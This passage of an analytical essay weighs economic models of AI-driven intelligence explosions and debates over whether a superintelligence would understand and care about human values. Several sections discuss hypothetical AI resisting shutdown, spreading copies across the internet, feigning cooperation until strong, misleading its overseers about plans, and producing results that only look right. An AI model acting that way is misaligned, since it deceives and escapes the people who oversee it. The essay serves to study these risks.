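If C stays fixed, this equation reduces to the first one, with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is therefore faster than exponential if λ is greater than β, that is, if the gain from extra researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. For example, r is 1.2 if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, but 0.8 if λ is 0.4 and β is 0.6.

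Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), whose report is one of the most cited in this debate, also use the letter r, but for the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. In Jones's notation, this is λ/β. Both versions of r exceed 1 when λ exceeds β, but their values otherwise differ. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.1, the exponent in the growth equation is 1.2, while Eth and Davidson's r is 3. Someone who used 3 as the exponent would predict a far faster explosion than Eth and Davidson do. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this confusion by calling λ/β "the return to research".

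### Estimating the return to research

The return to research is useful because economists can estimate it from past data. In Jones's equation, efficiency grows at a steady percentage rate only when growth in research inputs exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so that λ times the growth rate of inputs equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. Economists can therefore find λ/β by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of inputs, without measuring λ or β separately.

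Tadepalli collects several such estimates from Eth and Davidson, from Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, from Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, and from Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Source | Evidence | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields of software | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
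| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Language models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, which favours an explosion once AI has taken over the research. But only Ho and Whitfill's range for language models lies entirely above 1.

The answer also depends on what counts as an input. Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency, about 2.5 times a year, by that of laboratory staff, about 2.4 times a year. Cunningham and colleagues would also count the computing power that researchers use, and they assume that all inputs together have tripled each year. With that figure, Tadepalli's result would drop from 1.07 to about 0.84, which would change the conclusion from a slow explosion to a fizzle.

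Tadepalli argues that a return above 1 is also not enough. Jones's equation treats researchers as interchangeable, so that enough weak ones can replace any strong one. This implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible. In his model, research consists of many different tasks, all of them necessary. AI progress has to make AI more efficient at the tasks it can already do and also increase the share of tasks it can do.

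Making AI more efficient has limited effect unless AI also learns to do more kinds of tasks, and the reverse is also true. If AI becomes a thousand times more efficient at writing code but cannot choose which experiments to run, the people who choose them become the bottleneck. If AI learns to do every task but becomes no cheaper to run, the company only spreads the same amount of machine labour over more work.

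Tadepalli estimates how fast the range of tasks AI can do is growing by using METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 per cent of that growth to better software. He calculates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the research work that still needs people. The resulting return is 3.45, far above the 1 that an explosion requires, but the estimates range from 0.60 to 8.22.

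This is a bold extrapolation because it assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer, and that research projects vary in length in the same way as METR's tasks, the longest of which take a person about 16 hours. But it may take months to learn whether a research direction was the right choice, so the high figure for capability may overstate how much research a model can do.

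Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of them. He says the 49 per cent figure is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from the past. Efficiency was the weaker of the two returns in 80 per cent of the runs. None of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten.

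### How strong the feedback is now

Jones's equation with L = CA describes a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues want to know how strong the feedback is while people still do much of it. They define algorithmic efficiency by the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability, and find that its growth accelerates without outside help when:

a + (b × c) > 1

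All three numbers are elasticities, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 per cent. The first, a, is the direct effect of existing algorithms on the rate at which researchers improve them. It is below 1 in most fields because ideas get harder to find. The other two describe the loop through AI. The second, b, is how much the improvement of algorithms speeds up when AI becomes more capable, and c is how much AI's capabilities rise when algorithms get better. If a is 0.5, c is 1 and b is 0.4, the total, a + bc, is 0.9 and progress slows. If b rises to 0.6, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates.

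The condition generalizes r > 1, replacing 1 − β with a and λ with the product b × c. Its advantage is that b can have one value when AI fixes bugs and another when it runs the laboratory.

To apply the condition, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into one score. They ask how much each extra point on the index would have to contribute to research, and get a threshold of about 15 per cent. It takes three steps:

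1. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have research inputs, so the return to research is about 1.
2. Multiplying the computing power used for training by about 2.7 has added some 6.5 points to the index, and they assume that the same gain in efficiency would add as much.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must in turn multiply research effort by about 2.7, which is roughly 15 per cent a point.

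Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. On this calculation, Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

The estimate of how much each point adds to productivity is much cruder. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Between the two releases, Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. If 16 points multiply productivity by four, each point raises it by about 9 per cent.

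Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Research also speeds up by less than engineers do, because it needs computing power as well as labour. For both reasons, the true average is probably below 9 per cent. However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the first eight points had raised productivity by only 30 per cent, the last eight would have had to triple it, contributing about 15 per cent each. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the effect is probably growing, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

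The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. A separate estimate by Ho has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold each year instead of threefold. Using that figure in step 1 doubles the return to research and lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, so the current 9 per cent would already be enough. However, OpenAI reports a very large recent increase in the computing power it uses to run AI coders. If research inputs are now growing faster than threefold, the threshold is higher than 15 per cent.

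Cunningham and colleagues also estimate the same quantity from spending. Under standard economic assumptions, each point on the index raises research effort by the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers, multiplied by a factor that older data put between 0.15 and 0.3. For each point to raise research effort by 15 per cent, a company would have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI. No company publishes this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low. This somewhat supports their view that the threshold lies ahead, although the factor comes from 2023 and may well have changed.

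Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. It is probably most useful as a list of what companies would have to measure.

If an acceleration did start, it might be short. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies to training too, because AI may be good at improving only some of the processes involved. Some processes also have limited room for improvement. For example, a program that uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call a short acceleration of this kind a "growth spurt" and think such spurts are likely.

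### Feedback through chips and money

In the models so far, only software improves. But better AI can also help engineers design chips, and it can earn money to buy more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends Jones's model to a network of fields in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive.

Growth can accelerate in fields that improve each other, even if it would slow down in each field alone. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.8 per cent and chip research by 0.3 per cent, and a 1 per cent improvement in chips speeds up chip research by 0.8 per cent and software research by 0.3 per cent. Alone, each field falls short of the 1 per cent speed-up needed to keep its growth rate from falling. But when both improve by 1 per cent, research in each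 speeds up by 1.1 per cent, and growth accelerates. Money adds another feedback loop, since higher output pays for more research.

Davidson and colleagues use a simulation that they describe as simple and calibrate to recent trends. In it, AI fully automates software research and 5 per cent of research in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. They assume the full automation of software research and do not derive whether or when it will happen. The other sectors need surprisingly little automation. Davidson and colleagues add that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, which is the requirement Tadepalli tries to measure.

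Economic loops are slow, which is partly why Cunningham and colleagues leave them out of their calibration.

### Why infinite growth needs ever shorter generations

Ord thinks the usual equations make a singularity look too easy to reach. They assume that AI improves continuously and that each small gain immediately contributes to the next. In practice, a company designs a model, trains it and only then uses it to design the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. It plays the same role as the delayed neutrons in Yudkowsky's account of Fermi's reactor.

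If every generation of AI takes a year, only ten generations fit into ten years. Each adds a finite amount, however large, so ability is still finite after ten years or at any other date. Growth can still be very fast. If the gain in each generation is the square of the current level, ability grows as an exponential of an exponential. In the continuous version of the same model, ability would reach infinity in a finite time.

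An infinite result therefore requires infinitely many generations in a finite time, which is possible only if the generations get shorter. In 1985, Ray Solomonoff described a case in which AIs took over the work of doubling computer speeds and ran on the computers they improved. If the first doubling took two years, the AIs would then think twice as fast and need one year for the next, then half a year, then a quarter. Infinitely many doublings would take four years in total, since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 4.

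Shrinking is not enough by itself. If the generations last 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year, ¼ year and so on, they approach zero, but their sum grows without limit, so infinitely many of them take for ever. Ord's theorem gives the exact requirement. Ability becomes infinite in finite time if, and only if, two things are true:

- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- The gains in ability add up to an infinite total.

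A singularity depends mainly on how fast the generations shorten, but it requires both that their times add up to a finite total and that the gains in ability add up to infinity. If the generations take times of 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, the total is infinite, so there is no singularity even if ability explodes in every generation. If the times shrink slightly faster, so that their total is finite, there is a singularity even when each gain is smaller than the last, as long as the gains still add up to infinity.

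The theorem is sound, and it makes a literal singularity look very unlikely because some steps in improving AI take a minimum time. In Ord's examples, an AI can revise the software around a language model in seconds, but developing a better training process takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's best chips might take decades. The fastest loops also affect only a small part of the system and would probably soon run out of improvements.

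But progress could still be very fast with a minimum generation time. Suppose that in Solomonoff's example no doubling can take less than two months. The first four doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and after that the speed doubles every two months, or 64-fold a year. Ord expects roughly this pattern, in which progress would first accelerate as machines replaced people in the loop, then continue at a fast exponential rate set by the minimum generation time, and finally flatten as ability approached some ceiling. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade's worth of progress every year.

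Ord also concludes that whether growth reaches a singularity depends on the whole future course of the process, since faster stretches later can make up for slow ones. This is a reason not to rely too much on thresholds such as the 15 per cent. A measured elasticity above 1 is evidence for an explosion over the range measured, but it does not establish what happens beyond that range. He suggests also requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

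### Whether computing power would hold research back

In the simple models, a company with fixed computing power can keep adding AI researchers, because better software lets each chip run more of them. But researchers also need chips for their experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists this need and the need for training data among the frictions that may slow software progress. If a million AI researchers have to share the chips that a thousand people use now, most of them may spend their time waiting.

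Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that only about 10 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on the final training of models it released. The rest went on experiments and similar work. That share may overstate how much computing power experiments need, since researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to use them sparingly. Whether the need for experiments would stop an intelligence explosion depends on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments, for example by working out in advance which ones are worth running.

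Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, research needs labour and computing power in fixed proportions, much as lorries need drivers. Above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of computing power. Between 0 and 1, more labour helps, but only up to a ceiling. Suppose a company spends half its research budget on each. In the standard formula, an unlimited supply of researchers with no extra chips would then raise research output as follows:

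| σ | Most that unlimited researchers could achieve |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times current output |
| 0.8 | 16 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times |

If σ is 0.5, the bottleneck would end an intelligence explosion almost as soon as it started. If σ is 0.9, there is still a ceiling in principle, but AI could change radically before research came near it. Sceptics therefore need to show that σ is well below 1, not just below 1.

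Nobody knows the value. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it in 2025 from how AI companies changed their mix of staff and chips as relative prices changed. Their estimates range from fixed proportions to easy substitution, so both sides can cite them, and Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. Models of AI-driven growth typically use values between 0.5 and 0.67 for the substitution between tasks. Those figures draw on data about capital and labour in the whole economy, and there is no strong reason to expect AI laboratories to resemble it. Tadepalli's model allows values from 0 to 0.83, but it leaves out experiments and counts only the chips that run AI researchers.

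Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that algorithmic progress in training depends on scale. They estimate that new algorithms have improved the efficiency of initial training by about 2.5 times a year for the largest models but only 1.5 times a year for small ones. If so, part of what looks like pure software progress happened only because companies kept building larger models, and a company whose computing power stopped growing would make slower progress than the historical record suggests. Cunningham and colleagues work through an extreme version in which capability stops rising once there is too little computing power to use better algorithms.

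They also give the best reply, which is that researchers may have found algorithms that suit enormous training runs because they expected to have enormous training runs. If computing power were fixed, researchers would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. This seems plausible, but nobody has tested how much improvement they would find.

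An experiment could narrow the dispute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. Because this would be expensive, they also propose using AI labour instead of people, or running a survey, which a company could do in an afternoon, asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the chips or both.

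### How many researchers can work at once

Even with unlimited chips, there would be limits on how much research can be done in parallel, which Jones's λ only partly covers. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling the number of researchers always doubles the speed of progress, whether the company starts with a hundred or a hundred billion, so a large enough workforce could improve anything at any speed. Phil Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, disputes this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026).

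His example is a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test each improvement before starting the next. AI research also has steps that must happen in order. A training run consists of calculations that must wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more runs at once but don't make each run shorter. Researchers also have to divide up the work and learn from one another's results, which gets harder as their number grows.

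Trammell therefore adds to the model the technology for working in parallel, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. If this technology improves as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the usual results hold. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an explosion still occurs, but a slower one. If it improves only enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising. Historical data can't show which case applies, because the number of human researchers never grew fast enough to test the limit.

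Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion. Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since copies can start with the same knowledge and share every result. Each one may also become more intelligent, an improvement that does not depend on the number of copies. But copies tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

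A little direct evidence comes from METR, which set AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the gains were cheap at first but roughly levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. The test covered only one task, and the agents may already be out of date. Trammell proposes a fuller version in which progressively larger groups of agents would work on such a problem for a fixed period, to see when added agents begin to duplicate each other's work.

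### What the models measure

The models also have to assume that A can be measured on a meaningful scale. Ord points out that researchers have no agreed definition of intelligence, and that even if they agreed on which of two systems was more intelligent, they would still need a scale to say by how much. The same problem weakened Chalmers's proportionality thesis. Here it affects r, because the same machines can have an r of 1 on one scale and 0 on the logarithm of that scale.

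Measuring a quantity by its logarithm can change whether its growth counts as faster than exponential, but not whether it reaches a singularity, meaning infinity in finite time. If a quantity goes to infinity, its logarithm does too, at the same moment.

Other changes of scale do matter, and Ord's example is reliability. Suppose engineers measure how long a system works, on average, before it makes a mistake. If that time goes to infinity, the system has stopped making mistakes. Measured as accuracy, the same system has reached 100 per cent, which is finite. METR's time horizon is a similar measure. A system with an infinite horizon could complete every task of the type METR sets, at any length, but it might still be poor at learning from a few examples or at having original ideas.

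Economists mostly avoid the problem by modelling efficiency, which they can define. In the models that start from full automation, AI already does research as well as a person, and efficiency gains increase the number of such researchers that a given set of chips can run. Ord calls this an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion" and says that there is still no model of an actual intelligence explosion. He regards the efficiency models as something of a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and presumably would when that would bring greater gains.

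It is less clear how far efficiency alone would take AI towards vastly exceeding human ability, the second premise. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. More computing power, or better use of it, allows more attempts at these problems. Ord thinks that performance might level off, even with unlimited computing power, in work where nobody can write a program to score the answer. A singularity in efficiency could therefore happen without producing a system that was better than people at everything.

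## Arguments about whether such a system would understand people

The premise that self-improving systems would understand people does not settle whether a system could improve itself very far without mastering human language, or whether a system that knew what people value would act on that knowledge.

### Why self-improvement might require language

In *Conceptual-Linguistic Superintelligence*, David Jilk (2017) argues that an uncontrollable intelligence explosion requires systems that can each build a better successor without human help and keep people from interrupting the work. Jilk thinks a system can do neither without a "conceptual-linguistic faculty", the ability to organise experience into concepts and to reach those concepts through words.

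In people, words and experiences trigger each other. Someone who walks past a bank may think of the word "money", then her mortgage, then the smell of an old marble lobby, and then echoes. She can also use words to work out what will happen if she doesn't top up her account. Jilk thinks an AI's concepts would need to be connected to the world about as richly, though the AI would not have to make these connections the way a brain does. A database with thousands of entries like "a bank is a building" would not qualify, because its words are connected only to other words.

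A system needs knowledge to build a successor, and outside people's heads that knowledge exists mainly as words, diagrams and tools. Jilk gives the example of the speed of light, which appears in many equations in physics. To use those equations, a system has to know what light is, recognise it in the sun, lightning and fire, and understand the instruments that measure it. People have written all this down in ordinary language. Programmers could enter its value by hand, but the system would have the same trouble with every other concept in physics. Studying tools would not help much either, since it is very hard to work out how a chip functions without the concepts its designers used.

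Without language, then, a system would have to rediscover much of science before it could build even a copy of itself. It would have to learn how objects move, how to find and refine minerals, and eventually how to make transistors, without knowing in advance that it needed to learn these things. People took about 100,000 years to go from having modern mental abilities to nearly building AI. Jilk expects a machine to be faster, but still much slower than what most writers call a slow takeoff. He can't rule out that some unusual design would find a shortcut that human science missed, though he sees no evidence of one.

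To keep people from stopping it, a system would have to foresee what they might try, so it would need to understand their motives and plans at least as well as other people do. Jilk mentions how carefully the Allies concealed that they had broken the Enigma code in the Second World War. People could easily deceive a system in this way if it knew them only from patterns in their past behaviour.

If Jilk is right, a system that could win a struggle against people would understand their language and be able to predict their behaviour. It would also know something about their values, since it would have to know what they would fight to prevent. But it might not know what they would consider right if they reflected carefully.

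### A system that improves only its own software

A program could perhaps improve itself indefinitely without knowing anything about minerals or people. It could try out changes to its own code, measure which ones helped and keep those. Jilk argues that such a program would have no effects outside its computer and could not get more computing power than people had given it. If it had access to the internet, though, it might spread to every machine it could reach. He thinks this could be devastating but would not threaten human existence, because the program would need people's cooperation to go any further and would not know how to manipulate them.

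This reply shows only that self-improvement by a program without language would not be worrying, which is weaker than Jilk's main claim that such a program could not improve itself. It also assumes that people would want to withhold their help. AI companies want better AI and would go on buying chips for a program that kept improving, so the program would not need to manipulate anyone. It would not be self-sustaining in Jilk's sense, and people could still switch it off, but it might improve a great deal before they wanted to.

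Resisting people may not require understanding them either. Bacteria have become resistant to antibiotics without understanding people, because bacteria are numerous and vary. A program that copied itself widely and changed a little each time could be hard to remove for the same reason. But this is a much weaker kind of resistance than Jilk has in mind. It might save the program from being deleted, but it would not let the program defend a factory or a long research project against people determined to shut it down. His argument is most convincing about that kind of open conflict.

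### Language came before AI research

In 2017 Jilk thought that giving an AI a conceptual-linguistic faculty would take one or more scientific breakthroughs. He proposed treating progress towards such a faculty as a sign that superintelligence was close. A new system would need time to learn its concepts, during which people could test it and, if necessary, stop it.

Language models could write fluent text and follow instructions years before they were of much use in AI research. This is compatible with Jilk's argument that language is necessary for an intelligence explosion, since he did not say it was sufficient. It also makes the program without language largely hypothetical. Today's systems learned to write software from what people have written, including code and explanations of code.

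But language is a poor warning sign because it appears an unknown number of years before the event, so people cannot use it to decide when to act. Jilk could answer that language models lack the faculty he described, because they learn mostly from text and he wanted concepts that come from perceiving and acting. Whether that answer works depends on how much a system can learn about meaning from text.

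### Whether text alone can teach meaning

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot, even in principle, learn its meaning. *To Dissect an Octopus*, a commentary on the dispute, traces it to a blog post and the long Twitter argument that followed in 2018.

The conclusion of *Climbing towards NLU* depends on two definitions. The paper defines a language model as any system trained only to predict strings of text, and meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what the speaker intends to communicate by it. The system's training data therefore contains the language but not the speaker's intent.

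Bender and Koller illustrate this with an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. The octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands or anything on them, but it is extremely good at finding patterns, and eventually it can predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. Small talk goes well. When A announces that she has built a catapult for coconuts, the octopus can send back the sort of praise B has used before. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to defend herself. The octopus has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with anything, so it can't work out what she should do.

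One reply is that the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment has too little language to learn from. It has overheard only two people chatting, whereas a language model has been trained on a large share of what people have written about bears, sticks and emergencies. More text does not by itself answer Bender and Koller, since it is still only form. But text follows patterns that come from the world it describes. A system that has to predict the next move in thousands of written chess games will do best if it tracks where the pieces are, even if it has never seen a board. Similarly, predicting text about physical events well may require something like a model of those events.

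It also matters which part of meaning text is supposed to lack. Much of what people know about a word is how it relates to other words. Nobody has seen an electron, and everyone alive knows Napoleon only through words and pictures. Colour words seem harder, because no description tells a system what red looks like. But a system can still learn from text that scarlet is closer to orange than to blue. If the relations among colour words match the relations among the colours themselves, a few labelled examples might be enough to connect the two and supply what text leaves out.

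The most important reply is that few systems now in use learn only by predicting text. Developers also train them on pictures, let them run programs and see the results, and reward them for answers that human raters prefer. When a rater marks down an answer for missing the point of the question, the rating carries information about what the questioner meant, which the octopus lacked. These systems fall outside Bender and Koller's definition of a language model, so their argument may be correct about the systems it describes and still not apply to most of those that matter here.

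The arguments about risk depend less on whether a system grasps meaning than on what it can do, which is why Chalmers defined intelligence by outward behaviour. A system that reads a manual and then builds the machine has used human knowledge, and that is enough for Jilk's argument, whether or not the system understands the manual in some deeper sense. Still, the octopus example is partly about behaviour, because the octopus fails as soon as something new happens. Researchers can test whether language models fail in the same way.

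### Whether a superintelligence could misread "make people happy"

According to a well-known kind of story, a self-improving system that understands people could still ruin their lives by carrying out a simple instruction. In one version, programmers tell a superintelligence to maximise human happiness, and it puts everybody on a drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's reward system. Richard Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argues that the story is incoherent. He says the AI is supposed to be so intelligent that nobody can stop it, yet it believes that being kind to people might mean forcing them into something they violently reject, an idea that would make us doubt the sanity of any person who proposed it.

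The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had made a similar objection to Yudkowsky in 2006. Yudkowsky had imagined programmers who train a neural network to recognise smiling faces and then make an AI pursue whatever the network recognises. Once the AI is powerful enough, it fills the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that this AI is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human face.

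Yudkowsky thought that objections like this treat the AI as a ghost in the machine, a mind that exists before its code, reads it through and decides to correct the silly parts. In his view, no such mind exists, and the AI will act on any mistake in its code because the code produces everything it does.

Loosemore answers that no ghost is necessary, because programmers could add "checking code" that compares the AI's plans with what they say they intended. Yudkowsky had called a similar idea extremely good, but warned that an AI whose aim was to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains so that they approved of everything. Loosemore finds this odd, because an AI that has to ask before it acts can't rewire the programmers before asking them. He is right if the rule to ask first is strict, but the AI could still ask and describe its plan misleadingly, so programmers would have to specify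 what counts as asking.

He mainly argues against an assumption he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. An AI that follows it treats its conclusions as final, even when the engineers who built it explain that something has gone wrong. But Loosemore thinks a superintelligence would know that it can make mistakes, because some of its concepts are vague, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut its reasoning short when time runs out. He thinks it could not know this and still ignore it. An AI with this contradiction in its design would notice the problem and modify itself to take more of the context into account.

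The weakness of this argument is that it does not separate beliefs from goals. In the standard theory of rational choice, an agent picks the action *a* with the highest expected value:

Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *o* is a possible outcome, P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the agent does *a*, U(o) is how highly the outcome ranks under the agent's goal, and Σ means the agent adds up the results for all outcomes. An AI that knows it is fallible will revise P whenever it gets new evidence. If the engineers protest about the dopamine drip, it will conclude that they wanted something else. That changes its plans only if U depends partly on what the engineers wanted. If U depends only on dopamine, the AI can agree that its programmers made a mistake and continue with the drip. This involves no contradiction, so such an AI would have no reason to repair itself.

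Loosemore is more convincing about how engineers are likely to build AI. He contrasts a logical machine that has one explicit goal with a system in which many weak constraints act together, as they do in the brain. He notes that no machine of the first kind had reached human level when he wrote, while about seven billion human brains were examples of the second. Modern neural networks are much closer to the second kind. Their code contains no instruction to "maximise happiness", and they take account of context. This design makes crude literalism less likely, but it doesn't make a system kind, since the brains of murderers and swindlers work the same way.

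Alexander Kruel, another critic of Yudkowsky's predictions, reached a similar conclusion from the history of software. He argued that each generation of programs has been better than the last at understanding what people mean and at doing it. Anyone who expects a disaster therefore has to explain why software would become superhumanly good at understanding what people mean but suddenly far worse than earlier programs at doing it.

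Programs have been getting better at doing what people mean because people notice when they don't, complain and buy something else. This works as long as users can recognise a bad result and correct it. A system that understood its users very well could learn to produce results that only looked right, and a sufficiently powerful one could stop users from correcting it. The trend could therefore reverse at high levels of ability, although Kruel is right that those who predict a reversal need to explain why it would happen.

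### "The genie knows, but doesn't care"

In 2013, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky also works, answered an earlier version of Loosemore's argument with the slogan "the genie knows, but doesn't care." He argued that a superintelligence would understand what its programmers had meant better than they did, but that this understanding would not give it a reason to do what they meant.

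The slogan is easy to misread. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) points out that Bensinger's genie obeys its instructions. It follows the goal in its code too exactly, without caring about the intention behind the code.

Bensinger's argument depends heavily on the order of events. Like Yudkowsky, he imagined a seed AI that starts out simple. Its programmers have to write its goal at the beginning, when neither they nor the program fully understand human values. By the time the program does understand them, it is already acting on the flawed goal. The programmers can't avoid this by telling it to adopt human values once it is intelligent enough. They would have to write that instruction in code too, and the early program would not know what it meant. They also can't ask the finished superintelligence how they should have written the seed.

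Bostrom gave a similar account in *Superintelligence*. An AI with the final goal of making people happy might implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. It might well realise that its programmers had not meant this, but its goal would be to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant. Their intentions would matter to it only when considering them helped it reach that goal, for example if it needed to appear cooperative until it was strong enough to act.

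MIRI's 2017 technical agenda, which Barnett quotes, supports this with an example. Evolution "intended" sex for reproduction, in the loose sense that the desire for sex spread because it led to reproduction. People who learn this understand the process that produced their desires, but they keep those desires and do not give up contraception.

The comparison proves that someone can understand their maker's purpose without adopting it. It does not show that this usually happens when the maker is trying to pass the purpose on. Evolution had no way to explain a purpose to people, and it did not check on individuals and correct them. Parents do explain their purposes to their children and correct them, though the children only sometimes adopt those purposes.

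### What "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" was about

The dispute about what Yudkowsky and his colleagues had predicted centres on Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. In the essay, a man owns an Outcome Pump, an imaginary device that makes a chosen outcome happen by resetting time until it does. His elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The pump does not accept English, so he specifies the outcome as his mother's distance from the centre of the building, with further being better. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

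He could rule out explosions, but then she might fall from a window and break her neck. He could require that she survive, but he also cares whether she is burned, whether the rescue traumatises her and, to a lesser degree, whether the family dog gets out. Each correction leaves out something else. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

Many readers took the essay as a prediction that AI would have trouble understanding common sense, and in 2023 some of them said that language models had refuted it. In a note added at the top in May 2024, Yudkowsky called this reading a misrepresentation. He points out that the pump is not an AI and that the essay is about the algorithmic complexity of human values, meaning the length of the shortest complete description of them. He says this complexity matters to AI because it affects how much developers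 have to build into a superintelligence's goals. The essay is not about what a superintelligence could predict or understand.

The essay supports Yudkowsky on the main point. The pump has no mind, so it cannot misunderstand anyone, and the story is about how much the owner would have to specify. But Yudkowsky also writes about genies of different levels of intelligence, so readers have understandably taken the essay as a parable about AI. One reviewer of Barnett's post found the denial implausible. The note settles what Yudkowsky believed about understanding, but not whether he and his colleagues thought that writing down human values would be a large part of the difficulty.

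### Whether language models made values easier to specify

That is the question Barnett raised. He agrees that MIRI's researchers never expected a superintelligence to be ignorant of human values. His claim is that they distinguished two further problems and thought both were hard:

- **Specifying values**: producing a function that people can use to find out how good or bad any outcome is.
- **Getting an AI to care**: making a system pursue what that function ranks highly.

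A system that understands values might still lie about what it knows or say nothing, so specifying values takes more than building a system that understands them. Barnett argued that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that year, came close to solving the problem of specifying values. People could ask it whether an outcome was good or bad, and it would usually give a reasonable answer they could check. It also tended to do what users meant instead of what they literally said. He expected that later models would soon judge outcomes about as well as an average person.

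Barnett cites a 2017 talk by Nate Soares, another MIRI researcher, as evidence of what MIRI had expected. Soares discussed the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom keeps pouring until the room floods. He called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional picture of AI, and said that one difficulty was how much Mickey had left out of the broom's objective. Bensinger has also acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to handle language as well as GPT-4 does before it could match people in general science. Barnett suggests that they expected language ability to come too late to help with alignment.

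A year later, Barnett thought he had written the post carelessly, but he stood by its content. He restated the point without relying on what MIRI had said. Around 2015, he wrote, many people who worried about AI expected that a general system would pursue a badly specified goal rigidly and literally. Language models are fairly general systems, and they usually don't behave this way.

His historical claim seems mostly right, since the fable of the broom would be a strange choice for someone who thought specification was easy. It is harder to say how much the change should reassure anyone.

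Yudkowsky replied that it should reassure them very little. He said he had always considered it much easier to get human values into an AI's predictions than into its preferences. He compared progress on prediction to making better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would need bearings but is impossible for other reasons.

Another reply compared GPT-4 to a telephone. A programmer can write a very short program that dials a number and asks whoever answers what is good. The reply argued that this program specifies human values about as well as GPT-4 does, yet nobody thinks telephones solved part of the alignment problem. The comparison is useful, but it leaves out some of what is new about language models. A person on the telephone is slow and knows little about the situation, whereas a language model can review a million decisions a day, and developers can train another system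 on its verdicts.

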